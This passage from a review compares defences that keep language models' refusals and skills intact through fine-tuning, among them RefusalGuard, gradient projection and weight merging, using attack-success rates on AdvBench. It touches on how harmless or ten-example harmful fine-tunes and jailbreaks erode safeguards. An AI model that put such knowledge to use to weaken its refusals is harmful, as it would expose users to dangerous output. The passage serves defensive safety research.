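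With all eight task vectors added at full strength, ViT-B/32 reached 84.2% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 55.4% for linearised training without it and 19.9% for ordinary training. The specialists trained with the penalty were only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, with an implied accuracy of about 87% compared with 90%. The merged model still reached 83.6% when the penalty covered only the tasks learned earlier and the researchers tuned the coefficient.

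The subtraction experiment also gives unusually direct evidence about spillover, because one version fixed the coefficient at 1 regardless of the effect on the control task, ImageNet. Subtracting an ordinary task vector from ViT-B/32 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 44.7%. With the penalty, accuracy fell only to 62.5%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining loss of about four points is not negligible, and the researchers had included ImageNet specifically as a task to preserve.

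The language experiments used T5-small and GPT-2 small. On four language-understanding tasks, merged T5 models averaged 82.7% with the penalty and 74.2% with ordinary training. Yoshida and colleagues leave larger language models to future work, partly because linearised models require a lot of computing resources. In principle, a provider could include dangerous requests among the inputs the penalty protects. The penalty would then limit the update's first-order effect on those requests, but not necessarily on others.

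### Protecting the refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect refusals in a model's hidden states and leave its weights frozen. They train small modules that add a correction δ to the hidden states at chosen layers. Before training, they identify a few directions in the original model's hidden states that mediate refusals. They then minimise

task loss + λ × the average of ‖Pδ‖²,

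where P projects a correction onto those directions. The modules can still move the hidden states in any other direction without penalty.

The experiments used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion weights. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
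|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard prevented most of the damage and lowered task accuracy by about two points. It differs from LoRA in other ways besides the penalty, but Asif and Amiri also trained the same modules without the penalty. Attack success was 41% without it, 12% with a moderate penalty, and 7% with a strong one, the same as before training. So the penalty itself does seem to preserve refusals, though the strong one lowered the task score from 78.1% to 74.9%.

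After the three harmless fine-tunes, the RefusalGuard models refused at least 95% of AdvBench requests, yet 24% to 26% of their answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. A refusal shouldn't get such a rating, so at least one of the measures must be unreliable.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on just ten harmful examples. The attack success rate for Llama on AdvBench rose to 70.5% with LoRA but was only 0.9% with RefusalGuard. On tests of school mathematics, which was unrelated to the training data, the LoRA model scored 76.0% and the RefusalGuard model 67.0%. Ten harmful examples are unlikely to have improved LoRA's score, so RefusalGuard's update probably damaged mathematical ability more than LoRA's did. Asif and Amiri instead describe the difference as a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

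The penalty also applies only to the corrections at the chosen layers, on the task's own training inputs. Later layers can turn a change outside the refusal directions into a change along them, much as Nadaf's models became misaligned even though their weight updates avoided the persona directions. The low attack success rates suggest that this didn't happen often on the requests tested.

### Protecting skills from a safety update

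A developer may have the opposite concern, that safety training will damage useful skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, address it with orthogonal gradient projection. They compute one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. Before each step of safety training, they replace the safety gradient g with

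g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two reference gradients. To first order, the step then leaves the average loss on each reference set unchanged.

Two chat models were trained on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then on preferences. All scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Safety training | With projection | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Safety training | With projection |
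|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Refusing requests involving stereotypes | 89.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Language tasks with adversarial wording | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

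The projection recovered more than half of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions and nearly all of Qwen's. Ordinary safety training made Llama resist almost every jailbreak but reduced its refusals of requests involving stereotypes by 17 points, so testing only one kind of refusal can miss losses in another.

Sun and colleagues summarise ten tests by the average relative change from the original model, which rose from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama when they added the projection. That average is misleading because a small change in a score near zero is a large relative change. Llama's score on short factual questions rose from 0.3% to 3.3%, which alone added almost 16 points to the average, more than the entire 13.3-point improvement. The recovery in following instructions is better evidence that the method works.

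The projection worked only when the reference gradients were recomputed throughout training. After preference training, Qwen answered 1.6% of the short factual questions without projection and 1.5% with a projection fixed at the start. Recomputing the gradients every five steps raised this to 3.4%. This fits Springer and colleagues' objection that directions that are safe at the start of training may not stay safe. It also means a provider couldn't rely on a list of protected directions drawn up before training.

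Projection sometimes protected performance on inputs unlike the reference examples. With only 200 school mathematics problems as a reference, Qwen scored 3.4% on short factual questions after imitation training, compared with 0.8% without projection. But it scored 69.6% on adversarially worded tasks, almost the same as without projection and eight points below its original score. There was no obvious way to predict which unrelated abilities would benefit.

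Computing the extra gradients lengthened imitation training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed into the data took over four hours.

### Merging back towards the original model

The simplest repair takes place after fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, interpolate between the original model's weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ:

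(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ = θ₀ + λτ.

Shrinking the task vector does not change its direction, so to first order it reduces the wanted and unwanted effects by the same proportion. It can still help because behaviour often depends on thresholds. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when its refusal score is above zero and writes correct code when its coding score is above zero. Fine-tuning lowers the refusal score from 2 to −1 and raises the coding score from −1 to 5. To first order, applying half of the update gives scores of 0.5 and 2, so the model still refuses harmful requests and now writes correct code.

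Farn and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models after LoRA fine-tuning on reasoning, medical conversations, code and tool use. Merging often brought attack success close to the original model's level while maintaining or improving task performance. It also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama had lost. The researchers chose λ for task performance on held-out data, so this choice did not guarantee the safety result. Merging requires no safety data or further training.

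However, they tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. In the invented example, the repaired model refuses, but its refusal score has fallen from 2 to 0.5. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 1 would succeed against the repaired model but not the original.

The later *SafeMERGE* (2025) is more selective, merging layers with their counterparts in a separate safety-tuned model only where safety has degraded. It reports a better balance of safety and task performance than other defences across four language models. The provider has to train the safe model first, but can reuse it for later fine-tunes.

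### What did the studies test?

The studies protect different things, so success in one is only indirect evidence for another.

| Study | What the method uses to limit the update | Models | Tests outside the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The shape of the update | CLIP | Other image tasks |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Inputs from chosen tasks | CLIP, T5-small, GPT-2 small | Other image and language tasks, general text |
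| Asif and Amiri | Refusal directions in hidden states | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Harmful requests, mathematics, reasoning, instructions |
| Sun and colleagues | Gradients on 400 reference examples | Llama, Qwen | Knowledge, instructions, robustness, answer choices |
| Farn and colleagues | The original weights | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Harmful requests, instructions |

Of these five studies, Sun and colleagues' comes closest to measuring a safety disposition other than refusal. In their test, a model chooses between answers that differ in how helpful, honest or harmless they are. Safety training on preferences alone lowered Llama's score from 86.6% to 77.9%, and the projection brought it back to 83.7%. But a model can recognise the better answer without giving it, and none of the five studies tested whether a model deceives its users or how it treats someone in distress.

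The evaluations on ImageNet, on mathematics after training on ten harmful examples, and on adversarially worded tasks included inputs far from both the training task and the safety tests. In each case, the protected model still differed noticeably from the original or from the unprotected one. These evaluations measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's manner or honesty changes.

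### From a method to a particular update

If the provider trains the software company's coding update with RefusalGuard, the published results are good reason to expect less damage to refusals than ordinary LoRA would cause, but much weaker evidence that the update caused none. Asif and Amiri report four fine-tunes on harmless data, three of Llama and one of Gemma, and refusals largely survived in all four. Even if those were a random sample of customers' fine-tunes, four successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails about half the time.

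The provider could also use the final value of a penalty such as τJp to measure the company's own update. This would be more specific, but training has already lowered the value on the inputs used to compute it, so a low value there is weak evidence about other inputs. The provider would still have to test the model's answers to dangerous requests that weren't used in training, and it would need just as many requests even if the method worked well.
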